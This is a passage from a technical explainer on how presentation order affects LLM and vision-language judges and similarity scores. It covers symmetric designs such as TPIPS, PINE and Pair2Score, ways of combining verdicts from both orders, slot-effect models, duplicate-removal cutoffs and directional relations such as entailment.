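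Presentation order may not affect the overall result when one system is clearly better than the other. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker model with two judges, and the same model won all ten runs in both orders. The paper cautions that order could still matter for nearly tied systems, which it did not test at scale.

The systems at the top of a leaderboard are often nearly tied. When Liu and colleagues, the developers of OSCAR, included slot preference in their model of MT-Bench verdicts, GPT-4 replaced claude-v1 in first place, in agreement with human votes. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder. They describe their results as evidence against aggregate bias metrics, not as evidence "that bias is benign".

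Close pairs matter even more when evaluation is designed to be efficient. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a comparison provides about the strength gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the stronger item wins. This is 0.249 at a gap of 0.1 and 0.045 at a gap of 3, so the closer pair provides over five times as much information. Close pairs are better for determining the exact order of the items, although distant pairs are useful for detecting a bad judge. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* describes adaptive schemes that choose more informative comparisons. A scheme that does this by favoring close pairs would concentrate on the comparisons most likely to flip.

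Brocai and Becker used two sets of educational texts because they needed human ratings for each item, and they tested small models because larger ones already get close to the best possible results on these texts. They did not show that the same pattern holds for chatbot answers, image edits or the largest current models. The two GPT models could not be run deterministically, so some of their flips may be noise.

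### The case against tolerating flips

Others regard order dependence as a defect however large or small the difference in quality between the texts. Swapping two texts changes neither of them, so if one is better, a judge that reverses its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. If they are equally good, the correct verdict is a tie in both orders. An undecided judge could report that it is undecided, but one that picks whichever text comes first gives two contradictory verdicts.

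If a judge can't call ties and its swap consistency is c, its average accuracy over the two orders can't exceed (1 + c)/2, because when its choice changes with the order, it is right in exactly one of the two. For Gemma-3-4B on the readability texts, the limit is 61%. A teacher who used it to choose which of two passages to assign would get poor advice, even though its ranking of all 200 passages was moderately accurate.

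Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, call logical consistency, which includes giving the same verdict in both orders (swap consistency), a "foundational requirement" for dependable systems. They reworded the comparison prompt ten times and found that wordings with higher swap consistency generally also led to higher agreement with people. Across the ten models they tested without step-by-step reasoning, the rank correlation between swap consistency and human agreement was 0.93 for judging summaries, 0.94 for judging search results and 0.47 for ordering events in time.

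These correlations do not refute Brocai and Becker, because they measure agreement on individual pairs, which is one of the measures Brocai and Becker consider misleading. Some correlation is also expected, since a verdict that flips when the texts are swapped can be right in at most one of the two orders, which limits accuracy on pairs. The two studies reach different conclusions largely because one measures the accuracy of individual verdicts and the other measures the accuracy of the resulting ranking.

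Even for rankings, flips are tolerable only if there are enough comparisons for the errors to cancel out. Comparing every pair among 200 texts takes 19,900 comparisons, or 39,800 with both orders. An efficient sorting algorithm needs only about 1,300 because it infers the rest. If a beats b and b beats c, it assumes that a beats c without comparing them. One wrong verdict can then put a text on the wrong side of many others, with no further comparisons to correct it. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that models they had trained to be more consistent did better in ranking algorithms of this kind. An evaluator who sorts to save money therefore has more reason to reject a judge with many flips than an evaluator who can afford to compare every pair in both orders.

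## TPIPS: an image comparison model built to be symmetric

A developer who can't tolerate order effects can build a model whose output doesn't depend on the order of the items. A training penalty like Kumar and Joshi's makes disagreement between the two orders rarer, but only a network that treats both items alike rules it out.

TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity) is a vision-language model that scores how alike two images are in a named aspect, such as color, pose or lighting. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Adobe and UC Berkeley introduced it in July 2026 in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*. Two of its three versions process each image separately, while the third processes both images together and still gives a symmetric score.

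### Learning a similarity score from odd-one-out choices

People find it hard to score pairs of images consistently, so the researchers collected comparisons instead. Annotators saw three images in a triangle and chose the one that differed most in each aspect. Their choice could differ between aspects, such as lighting and pose. The task doesn't order the images within a pair, because choosing image 3 means that images 1 and 2 are the most alike.

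For each triplet, a language model wrote three versions of a description, varying them in several ways, and an image generator turned them into pictures. Five people judged each triplet and could answer "can't tell". The dataset contains 24,342 triplets and about 1.04 million votes.

During training, the model scores all three pairs in a triplet. A high similarity between two images counts as evidence that the third is the odd one out:

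P(image 3 is odd) = exp(s₁₂/τ) / [exp(s₁₂/τ) + exp(s₁₃/τ) + exp(s₂₃/τ)].

Here s₁₂ is the similarity of images 1 and 2, and τ, set to 0.05, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If s₁₂ = 0.80, s₁₃ = 0.70 and s₂₃ = 0.65, the model gives images 3, 2 and 1 probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, respectively. If four annotators chose image 3 and one chose image 2, training pushes these probabilities toward 80%, 20% and 0%.

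Adding the same amount to all three similarities leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model learns which pair in a triplet is most alike, but not what a score of 0.8 means. Anyone who needs a fixed cutoff has to find it with other data. The formula doesn't make the scores symmetric, so the symmetry has to come from the network.

### Late, mid and early fusion

All three versions start from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a VLM that computes embeddings. They differ in where the two images meet.

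In late fusion, the model reads one image at a time with an instruction such as "Represent the similarity of the image based on lighting". Its final vector is the image's embedding, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.

Mid fusion also processes the images separately, but compares the model's internal vectors at 20 layers. It subtracts the vectors for corresponding parts of the two images, weights the differences according to the aspect, and squares them. The result is symmetric because (u − v)² = (v − u)².

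Early fusion puts the aspect, the first image, the second image and two extra tokens called registers in one sequence. The model divides each image into patches, which it handles much as it handles words. Every patch can use information from every patch of both images, so the model can compare details directly. Each register then collects information only from the aspect and its own image, and the score is the cosine of the two registers' final vectors.

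Although a register reads only one image, its vector depends on both, because the patches have already exchanged information. Let g(a;b) be the vector of the register that reads a when b is the other image. The scores in the two orders are

s(a,b) = cos(g(a;b), g(b;a)) and s(b,a) = cos(g(b;a), g(a;b)).

These are equal because they compare the same two vectors. But this works only if the network applies the same function g in both slots, which ordinary joint encoding does not do.

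### What the guarantee requires

The network has to meet three conditions:

- **Positions:** Patches at the same place in the two images have the same coordinates. By default, the second image often gets a later position than the first.
- **Attention between images:** Patches of each image can attend to all patches of both. With causal attention, only the second image could draw on the other.
- **Registers:** Both registers start from the same learned vector and have the same position. The second register's access to the second image mirrors the first register's access to the first.

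Under these conditions, a patch of image a enters the first layer with the same vector and position, and attends to the same set of tokens, whichever slot a is in. Attention computes a weighted sum of vectors, which doesn't depend on their order, so the patch also leaves the layer with the same vector in either case. The same argument applies to every later layer. After a swap, the first register attends to what the second one attended to before, and their final vectors trade places.

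The design also guarantees that an image has a similarity of 1 with itself, because both registers then read identical information. The BERT classifiers that labeled some identical sentences "not a paraphrase" lacked this guarantee.

The score is useful only if each register reads just one image. If both registers read both images, they would have the same starting vector, position and inputs, so their final vectors would be identical. The score would still be symmetric, but it would be 1 for every pair of images.

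Sharing positions between two statements causes a problem if all their tokens can attend to one another. In an example from *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025), one statement calls Paris great and another calls London awful, and the model can't match each adjective to its city. *Set-LLM* solves this by blocking attention between the statements.

TPIPS allows this attention, so the patches' positions don't indicate which ones come from the same image. This is probably less harmful for images, because the VLM's image encoder has already given each patch some information about its surroundings. The registers also keep the images separate at the end.

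The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gets 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. Swapping the images can change the order of such additions, so the *TPIPS API reference* describes the score as independent of order "apart from numerical noise".

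This effect is usually small. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) found that position encoding and causal masking were the main causes of order dependence in three small VLMs, and that numerical precision was a lesser cause. Egressy and Stühmer guarantee identical outputs by running their model at higher precision, which makes it slower.

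The model card for the early-fusion version, *TPIPS*, describes the score as "symmetrized over both orderings", which suggests that the software averages the scores from the two orders. If the design works as described, averaging would only remove rounding differences. Averaging would also make a swap test of the final score uninformative, so a tester would have to compare the two scores before they are averaged.

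### Agreement with human choices

The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen annotator picked the same image as the model. The first test used 2,000 triplets kept out of training. In the second test, people saw a reference image and the outputs of two image-processing programs, and chose the output closer to the reference.

The table includes LPIPS and DreamSim, two earlier similarity measures that can't take an aspect into account. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each pair from 0 to 10 in both orders, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

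| Method | Odd one out | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% | 50% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% | 69.5% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, before training | 58.3% | 73.5% |
| TPIPS, mid fusion | 63.8% | 75.9% |
| TPIPS, late fusion | 64.1% | 77.9% |
| TPIPS, early fusion | 64.7% | 79.3% |
| Human consensus | 67.5% | about 89% |

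On the odd-one-out test, the gap to human consensus was 2.8 points for early fusion and 9.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human consensus is the probability that two votes drawn at random from the same case agree, so a model can score above it. For example, if four people choose one image and one person chooses another, the consensus is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but a model that picks the majority's choice scores 80%.

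The consensus figure also overstates how often two different people agree, because the same vote can be drawn twice. With an average of 4.7 votes per case, this happens about a fifth of the time. After correcting for this, two different annotators agree roughly 59% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with annotators at about that rate, and TPIPS agreed with them more often.

Most of the improvement came from the training data rather than from joint encoding. On the first test, training with late fusion raised the base model's agreement by 5.8 points, and early fusion added another 0.6. On the second test, the difference between the two was 1.4 points. The reported standard errors are 0.2 points on the first test and 0.5 on the second, but they don't include variation between training runs.

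Much of late fusion's advantage over DreamSim comes from comparing images on the named aspect. On the question of which image differed most overall, late fusion scored 66.5% and DreamSim 65.1%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

The researchers did not train an order-dependent version of early fusion, so it isn't clear whether the symmetric design reduces accuracy. The closest comparison is a model they trained to take all three images as input and pick the odd one out. It scored 65.0%, only 0.3 points more than early fusion, despite having the third image. It needed six runs per triplet, one for each order of the images, and it can't score a single pair.

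Late fusion takes much less computation for large collections. Comparing every pair among 10,000 images takes 10,000 model runs with late fusion, because the embeddings can be stored and reused, but 49,995,000 with early fusion, which needs a separate run for each pair. Stored embeddings work for only one aspect, though, so a user who wants to compare both lighting and pose has to encode every image twice. Training took 4.5 hours on eight GPUs for late fusion and 8 hours for early fusion.

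TPIPS also has errors that a swap test can't detect. When the researchers asked late fusion to compare images by the number of objects, an image of two ducks scored higher with other pairs of ducks than with pairs of other objects. The model had not fully separated the number of objects from their type.

### Position-invariant inference

TPIPS required a new dataset and further training. Wang and colleagues, who traced order effects to causal attention and position encoding, instead changed how existing language models run. Their method, position-invariant inference (PINE), needs no training and makes two changes in every layer:

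1. Tokens in each item can attend to the other items, whichever comes first in the prompt. Attention within an item stays causal, so the model can still use word order.
2. The method replaces the items' original positions. When an item's tokens draw on the rest of the prompt, that item counts as the last one. The method arranges the others by how much attention they would get if positions were ignored, with the most relevant item closest.

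In the earlier example, "They cut the forecast" and "They lowered the outlook for spring", PINE lets "forecast" draw on "outlook" and "outlook" draw on "forecast", each as if the other sentence had come earlier. When the model writes its answer, PINE treats the sentence that gets more attention as the one positioned closer to the answer.

These calculations don't use the original order of the items, so that order can't affect the output of any layer. The proof requires both changes in every layer and attention head. If two items are equally relevant, the rule for breaking the tie must also ignore their original order.

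The proof assumes that each item is a fixed block of text. In a prompt for a preference verdict, the blocks may include the labels "Answer A" and "Answer B". If a swap moves the answers but leaves the labels in place, the blocks change, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the model could still favor whichever answer is labeled A.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, a collection of 23 datasets in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of the same models run normally on answers in random order.

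| Judge | All tasks: normal / PINE | Reasoning tasks: normal / PINE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8% / 66.7% | 65.3% / 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0% / 77.4% | 78.9% / 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 72.8% / 71.8% | 68.2% / 69.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4% / 84.5% | 85.5% / 91.3% |

Of the nine models Wang and colleagues tested, only Qwen 1.5 72B did worse overall with PINE. But the gains were mostly in reasoning, and accuracy often fell on safety questions and difficult chats. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on safety questions fell from 69.6% to 67.7%. They also found that the modified models sometimes followed instructions less well, for example by answering the user's question instead of comparing the two answers.

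PINE took about twice as long as a normal run when judging two answers. Running both orders and combining the results also takes twice as long, and was nearly as accurate overall, at 65.9% for Llama 3 8B compared with 66.7% for PINE. PINE scored 4.4 points higher on reasoning, but it requires control over the model's attention, which providers of closed models don't offer.

The method is more attractive with many items. In a test with 20 documents, it took about eight times as long as a normal run, while trying every order would take more than two quintillion runs.

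Simpler designs give the items the same positions and block attention between them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B with such a design scored only 61.7% on RewardBench. Cheng and colleagues also lost accuracy when they adapted such a design to VLMs, but they improved accuracy by training the modified models to imitate the originals. The trained models' results were comparable to or better than a majority vote over several orders, and they needed only one run per question.

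Wang and colleagues tested PINE on preference verdicts, not similarity scores. The guarantee would also make similarity scores symmetric, but their accuracy is unknown.

### Pair2Score: subtracting separate scores

For preferences, a model can avoid order effects without reading the items together. Hallaç and Oğul (2026), in *Pair2Score*, use a small Llama model to give each essay its own quality score, s(a) or s(b). The preference for a over b is

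Δ(a,b) = s(a) − s(b).

If a scores 2.3 and b scores 1.8, the margin is 0.5 in favor of a, and reversing the order gives −0.5. A preference verdict needs this change of sign. The scores also rule out cycles, since a model that scores a above b and b above c must score a above c. But the margin can't measure similarity, because two essays of equal quality may have nothing else in common.

Training rewards the model for giving the better essay a high Bradley-Terry probability σ(Δ) of winning. Hallaç and Oğul always put the better essay first in the training data. A model that read both essays together could learn to answer "first" every time. Pair2Score can't learn that shortcut, because any constant it adds to every essay's score cancels in the subtraction.

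Hallaç and Oğul trained the model first to compare essays and then to predict teachers' grades for grammar, vocabulary and syntax, to test whether the first stage helped with the second. They tried eight versions of this training on 3,911 essays by English learners, and compared them with a model trained on grades alone. They measured agreement with human graders using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large errors more heavily.

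| Trait | Grades only | Best two-stage version | Two-stage versions that beat grades only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.679 | 0.682 | 1 of 8 |
| Vocabulary | 0.614 | 0.620 | 2 of 8 |
| Syntax | 0.647 | 0.650 | 1 of 8 |

Hallaç and Oğul emphasize that the best two-stage version beat the grades-only model in 11 of 15 runs, by an average of 0.012 over all 15. But they picked the best of eight versions separately for each run, after seeing the test results. If all nine models were equally good and their results varied independently, at least one of the eight would beat the grades-only model in about 13 of 15 runs, so these results are not good evidence that the comparison stage helps with grading.

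Accuracy on the comparisons was also almost uncorrelated with the quality of the final grades (a correlation of 0.05). Guaranteeing consistent comparisons doesn't ensure that what the model learns from them will be useful for another task.

The comparison stage makes training take more compute, but the trained model takes little compute to run. Ranking a set of essays takes one run per essay, while a prompted judge needs two runs for every pair it compares in both orders. The model needs fewer runs because it processes each essay separately, so it can't use one essay to detect something about another.

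## Using order-dependent scores in rankings and duplicate removal

Most evaluators use a judge they can't modify, so they can't make it symmetric by design, as TPIPS is. They can only choose which input orders to run and how to combine the results. These choices can change which system wins a comparison or which photographs a script deletes.

### One comparison, several win rates

Suppose a judge compares the answers of systems A and B to 100 prompts and always names a winner. A wins on 40 prompts in both orders, and B wins on 30 in both. On the remaining 30, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. A's win rate then depends on how the evaluator handles order:

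| Policy | Judge calls | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 100 | 70% |
| A always second | 100 | 40% |
| Random order | 100 | 55% on average |
| Both orders, averaged | 200 | 55% |
| Both orders, agreeing verdicts only | 200 | 57.1% of 70 prompts |
| Preference model with a slot term | 100 or more | about 55.5% |

Comparing two systems in only one order can make weak evidence look strong. If A wins 70 of 100 comparisons, a significance test that assumes no position bias would strongly favor A, because equally good systems would give A 70 or more wins only about once in 25,000 tries. When each prompt is run in both orders, A wins 40 prompts and B wins 30. Two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time.

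### Random order

Randomizing the order for each prompt requires no extra model calls. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* as an aggressive remedy that can work at a large scale.

In the example, each system now has an even chance on the 30 prompts that depend on order. A's win rate is 55% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and B has about a 2% chance of coming out ahead. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points. Showing A first on exactly half of the 100 prompts reduces the standard deviation only slightly, from 2.7 to 2.3 points.

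*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares random and exactly balanced orders for a related problem, in which a judge picks a score from a list and the list's order affects its choice. With ten runs per item, scores from the two methods agreed with human scores about equally well in 10 of 12 tests. Balanced orders did better than a fixed order in 8 of the 12, mainly for the judges with the strongest position bias.

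Random order removes the bias from the total but not from the individual verdicts. Position still decides 30 of them, and nobody can tell which ones. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used this policy with GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions, and 1,102 times it picked the response that people had rejected, compared with 817 times for a method based on the facts in each response. Position may have decided some of those verdicts, but we can't tell how many from one run per pair.

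### Averaging both orders

Running every comparison in both orders gives A one win on each of 40 prompts and half a win on each of 30, for a win rate of 55%. This removes the variation from choosing the order at random, but it doubles the number of comparisons and leaves 30 prompts without a winner.

Running the model a second time with the order reversed isn't always worth the money. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. On 439 pairs of answers, averaging the probabilities from both orders changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

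They also tested seven ordinary language-model judges. For the five from 2026, swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict at most 6 percentage points more often than repeating the prompt did. The difference was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. An evaluator using a recent text judge could therefore run both orders on a sample first, and do the same for the rest only if many verdicts change. Skipping the sample would be risky, because Huang and colleagues found large order effects that same year in some of the judges they used for image edits.

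If the judge provides probabilities, the result can depend on whether the evaluator combines the two orders before or after picking a winner. Suppose a judge puts the chance that answer a is better at 90% when a comes first and 40% when b comes first. Picking a winner in each order produces one verdict for a and one for b, which is a tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives 65%, so a wins.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on RewardBench, counting a tie as half right. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, combining the orders before picking a verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. The judge's verdict often changed with the order, but its probabilities still showed which answer it favored more strongly. With GPT-4o, in a version of the test without a "tie" option, accuracy rose only from 88.4%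 to 88.6%.

### Keeping only the verdicts that agree

Zheng and colleagues preferred a more conservative rule for MT-Bench. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any disagreement counts as a tie. The rule is still in use, for example in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

A's win rate depends on how the evaluator treats ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the rate is 55%, the same as with averaging. If the evaluator drops the ties, it is 40/70, or 57.1%. Dropping them exaggerates the difference between the systems, because the pairs whose verdicts flip with order are often the close ones. The distortion can be severe with a more order-dependent judge. If A won 10 prompts in both orders, B won 5 and the other 85 depended on order, A's win rate would be 52.5% with ties included and 66.7% without them, with the second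 figure based on only 15 prompts.

The loss of data was substantial for MT-Bench too. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on the first question of each conversation. Agreement was 66% across 1,343 votes when they counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, and 85% across the 859 votes left after they excluded ties. Part of the increase comes from having fewer possible verdicts, because two judges choosing at random would agree 33% of the time with ties and 50% without them. Some of the ties were genuine, so the 36% of votes excluded isn't a measure of order dependence.

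Treating disagreements as ties can also discard correct verdicts. Soumik (2026) tested this rule on several judges in *Judging the Judges*, a different paper from the one of that name by Shi and colleagues. The rule raised Gemini Flash's accuracy by 4.7 points, but on deliberately misleading cases from the benchmark LLMBar it lowered every judge's accuracy by 3 to 13 points. When a pair's verdict flips with the order, a single run is right half the time on average, so calling the pair a tie lowers average accuracy if the benchmark counts ties as wrong, but not if it counts them as half right.

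A better prompt can lead to fewer ties. Soumik found fewer disagreements when the prompt included a scoring rubric and asked the judge to reason step by step. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three examples of good verdicts, though the longer prompts cost four times as much. They cautioned that higher consistency may not mean higher accuracy.

Some pipelines discard inconsistent verdicts instead of recording them as ties. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) repeatedly edits photographs of products, houses, hotels and people to make vision-language models more likely to choose them. In one of its methods, a judge's vote counts only if it picks the same image in both orders. Another repeats an inconsistent comparison, for up to three attempts.

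Repeating a comparison in both orders until the two verdicts agree filters out position bias but not random noise. A judge that always picks the first image will never give the same verdict in both orders, however many times the comparison is repeated. A judge that guesses at random will give matching verdicts half the time, so it has an 87.5% chance of appearing consistent within three attempts.

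### Estimating the slot effect

An evaluator can estimate the slot effect as part of the model that turns verdicts into rankings, instead of canceling it. OSCAR does this with a constant term for the first slot. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for collections with both human and model judgments.

For each pair, their model has a preference θ, which is positive if a is better, and for each judge a slot effect β, which is positive if the judge favors the first slot. The log-odds that the judge picks a over b, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, are

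ℓ(a first) = 2θ + 2β and ℓ(b first) = 2θ − 2β.

A third parameter controls how often the judge calls a tie, but it cancels in the ratio. Adding or subtracting the two equations separates preference from position:

θ = [ℓ(a first) + ℓ(b first)]/4 and β = [ℓ(a first) − ℓ(b first)]/4.

The judge in the OSCAR example picked a 96% of the time when a came first and 23% when it came second. The log-odds are 3.2 and −1.2, so θ is 0.5 and β is 1.1. Without the slot effect, the log-odds would be 2θ = 1, or a 73% chance of picking a. Averaging the two probabilities gives only 60%. In this model, averaging always favors the answer the judge prefers but understates the strength of that preference.

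With one order, only the sum θ + β is known.

Judges usually return a verdict without a probability, so BayesJudge combines evidence from many swapped pairs and updates its estimates as new verdicts arrive. Zhang, Meng and colleagues applied it to three judges that compared summaries from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. The table shows the estimates, what they imply for two equally good summaries, and the number of pairs on which each judge's verdict changed after a swap.

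| Judge | Slot effect β | Implied share of non-tied verdicts for the second slot | Pairs that changed | Second both times | First both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% | 142 | 68 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% | 329 | 273 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% | 908 | 794 | 1 |

In the remaining pairs that changed, the judge did not pick the same slot both times. For example, it could have picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other.

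When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts after the two summaries were swapped, it almost always chose whichever came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no average position bias, but 142 of its verdicts still changed with the order. A constant preference for one position can't explain changes in both directions. Because the prompts weren't repeated, it is unclear how many of the changes were noise, even though the judges ran at temperature zero.

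Including the slot term modestly improved the model's predictions for held-out SummEval data, raising the average probability of the observed judgments by about 14%. The model leaves out other influences, such as summary length, and assumes that each judge's bias stays the same over time.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues recommend combining a few judges with opposite slot biases, so that the biases cancel. Their simulation only partly supports this. A pair of such judges had a final error of 0.082, compared with 0.131 for a single unbiased judge. But a single judge that favored the second slot had a slightly lower error than the pair, at 0.078.

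For systems A and B, a simple model needs one term for the preference between them and one for the effect of slot. A wins 70% of comparisons when shown first and 40% when shown second. These rates correspond to log-odds of 0.85 and −0.41, whose average gives a corrected win rate of 55.5%. Averaging the two win rates directly gives 55%, so the slot term adds little when every prompt runs in both orders. It is more useful when the orders are unbalanced. If a script showed A first on 80 of the 100 prompts, A's raw win rate would be about 64%, but the model could still recover a figure near 55.5% because it compares the results from the two orders.

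The slot term corrects the total but does not show what happened on any one prompt. It treats position as having a constant effect, whereas in the example position decides 30 verdicts and has no effect on the other 70. An evaluator who needs to know which answer is better on a particular prompt still has to run both orders.

### Duplicates at a cutoff of 7

When a script removes duplicates, a small difference in a similarity score can decide whether it deletes an item. Suppose a judge rates the similarity of photographs from 1 to 10, and the script treats a pair as duplicates if the score is at least 7. If a pair scores 8 in one order and 6 in the other, whether it counts as a duplicate depends on which photograph comes first. If the script compares each photograph with those after it in the folder, renaming a file could change what it deletes.

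Taking the mean, minimum or maximum of the two scores makes the result symmetric, but the three rules disagree about which pairs are duplicates:

| Scores in the two orders | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 7, duplicate | 7, duplicate | 7, duplicate |
| 8 and 6 | 7, duplicate | 6, different | 8, duplicate |
| 7 and 6 | 6.5, different | 6, different | 7, duplicate |
| 10 and 4 | 7, duplicate | 4, different | 10, duplicate |

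Taking the minimum of the two scores requires a pair to pass in both orders, which makes wrongful deletions less likely but leaves more duplicates in the collection. Taking the maximum accepts a pair that passes in either order. This suits a search for test questions that have leaked into training data, where a missed duplicate does more harm than a false alarm that a person can check. The mean is a compromise, but it treats a pair with scores of 10 and 4 like a pair with two scores of 7, even though the pair with unequal scores should be checked again.

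Taking the maximum, minimum or mean of the scores from the two orders also changes how many pairs pass the cutoff, even if order has no effect. Suppose the cutoff is 7 and a judge gives a pair a 6 or an 8 with equal probability each time, whatever the order. A single score passes 50% of the time, the maximum of two scores passes 75% of the time, and the minimum passes 25% of the time. The mean also passes 75% of the time, because 6 and 8 average exactly 7, but it would pass only 25% of the time if the script required a score above 7. An evaluator who starts combining two orders should therefore choose the cutoff again, using pairs that people have labeled.

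### Symmetric scores that don't fit together

Making every score symmetric doesn't ensure that the scores are consistent with one another. Suppose a judge gives these scores to three photographs:

| Pair | Scores in the two orders | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 9 and 7 | 8 |
| b and c | 8 and 8 | 8 |
| a and c | 3 and 1 | 2 |

If distance is defined as 10 minus the score, the distance is 2 between a and b, 2 between b and c, and 8 between a and c. The triangle inequality requires the distance between a and c to be at most 2 + 2 = 4. Averaging made each pair's score symmetric, but the resulting distances still violate the triangle inequality.

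Order can therefore affect the result again when the script forms groups, even if the scores are symmetric. Suppose the script goes through the photographs one at a time and deletes any that duplicates one it has kept. If it starts with a, it keeps a and c and deletes b. If it starts with b, it keeps only b.

Linking all duplicates into a single group removes the dependence on file order but puts a and c together, although their score is only 2. Requiring every pair in a group to score at least 7 keeps them apart, but b could then join either one. The script needs a rule for such cases that doesn't depend on file order, such as keeping the photographs with the highest resolution.

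The same problem arises when companies merge databases. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Match, Compare, or Select?* that language models usually judge each pair of records separately, which ignores how the decisions constrain one another. In one of their examples, a model must match a paper from the 2001 VLDB conference to its entry in another database, which also lists a 2003 journal article with the same title. If neither database contains duplicates, at most one entry can be correct, but a model that sees one pair at a time might accept both.

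The traditional way to group duplicate records is to build a network of similarity scores and divide it into clusters. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried showing a model a record with all its candidate matches at once and asking it to pick one. This improved F1 by an average of 16.02% over judging each candidate separately, but accuracy depended on where the correct match appeared in the list. Their final method first shortens the list, which reduces the position effect. In one version of that first step, the model compares two candidates with the original record. They ran each comparison in both orders and gave a candidate two points for winning both and one point for winning once.

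A symmetrized table can also fail in methods that require a kernel, such as support vector machines and Gaussian processes. A kernel is a table of similarities that could be the dot products of some set of vectors. As with the scores for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, no vectors fit the three means. Dividing them by 10 gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, but if two of the cosines between three vectors are 0.8, the third must be at least 0.28. With such a table, a Gaussian process can produce negative variances, and training a support vector machine may no longer be guaranteed to find the best solution. Ghiasvand and colleagues' correction, which removes negative eigenvalues, makes the table valid by changing some scores. Clustering methods that only need a symmetric table can use the uncorrected means.

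### When to keep the two directions apart

Combining the scores from the two orders is a mistake if swapping the items changes the question. *Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval* (Tharwat, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to find photographs of a particular object. The prompt labels one image the query and the other the candidate, and asks whether the exact object in the query appears in the candidate. The model answers 1 or 0, and the score is the probability of 1 relative to 0.

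A photo of a kitchen with a mug on a shelf is a correct match for a close-up of that mug. If the kitchen photo is the query instead, it isn't clear which object the model should look for. Averaging the two scores would therefore lower the kitchen photo's rank in a search for the mug, even though it shows the mug.

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect the ranking. A search based on embeddings scored 33.4 out of 100 for ranking quality on ILIAS, a large test of this task. Reordering its top 1,000 results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the score to 41.0 with a generic prompt and 54.4 with the prompt about the object. The prompts may differ in more than their direction, so it's unclear how much of the difference between these two scores comes from direction.

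Keeping the query in the same slot also prevents a constant bonus for the other slot from changing the ranking, because the bonus raises every candidate's score equally. To look for more complicated slot effects, an evaluator can swap the two images but keep each one's "query" or "candidate" label, so that the question stays the same.

Entailment, where the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another, is directional too. "A dog is running in the park" entails "An animal is outdoors", but not the reverse. If a model gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for the two directions, their average of 0.5 is far from both.

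Some applications need a symmetric result from these directional judgments. One is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 to measure a language model's uncertainty. To compute it, one asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. If p is a group's share of the answers, a simple version of the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups, which is zero when every answer means the same thing.

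Suppose a model is asked several times where a treaty was signed, and it answers "Paris" five times, "the city of Paris" three times and "France" twice. "Paris" entails "France", but "France" does not entail "Paris". If answers must entail each other to be grouped together, they form groups of eight and two, with an entropy of 0.50. If one direction were enough, all ten would form a single group with an entropy of 0, and the model would appear certain even though two of its answers named only the country.

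Requiring entailment in both directions is equivalent to applying a cutoff to the minimum of the two scores. Unlike in the duplicate example, scores of 0.95 in one direction and 0.05 in the other are expected here and informative, because entailment can hold in only one direction. The evaluator judges each direction separately and combines the results only at the end to decide whether the texts have the same meaning, which is a symmetric relation.

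### What to report

Because the same verdicts can produce win rates of 55% and 57.1%, a published result should include enough detail for readers to recompute it:

- whether the order was fixed, random or run both ways, and how many judge calls this took
- how many verdicts changed after a swap, and how many of those changes favored each slot
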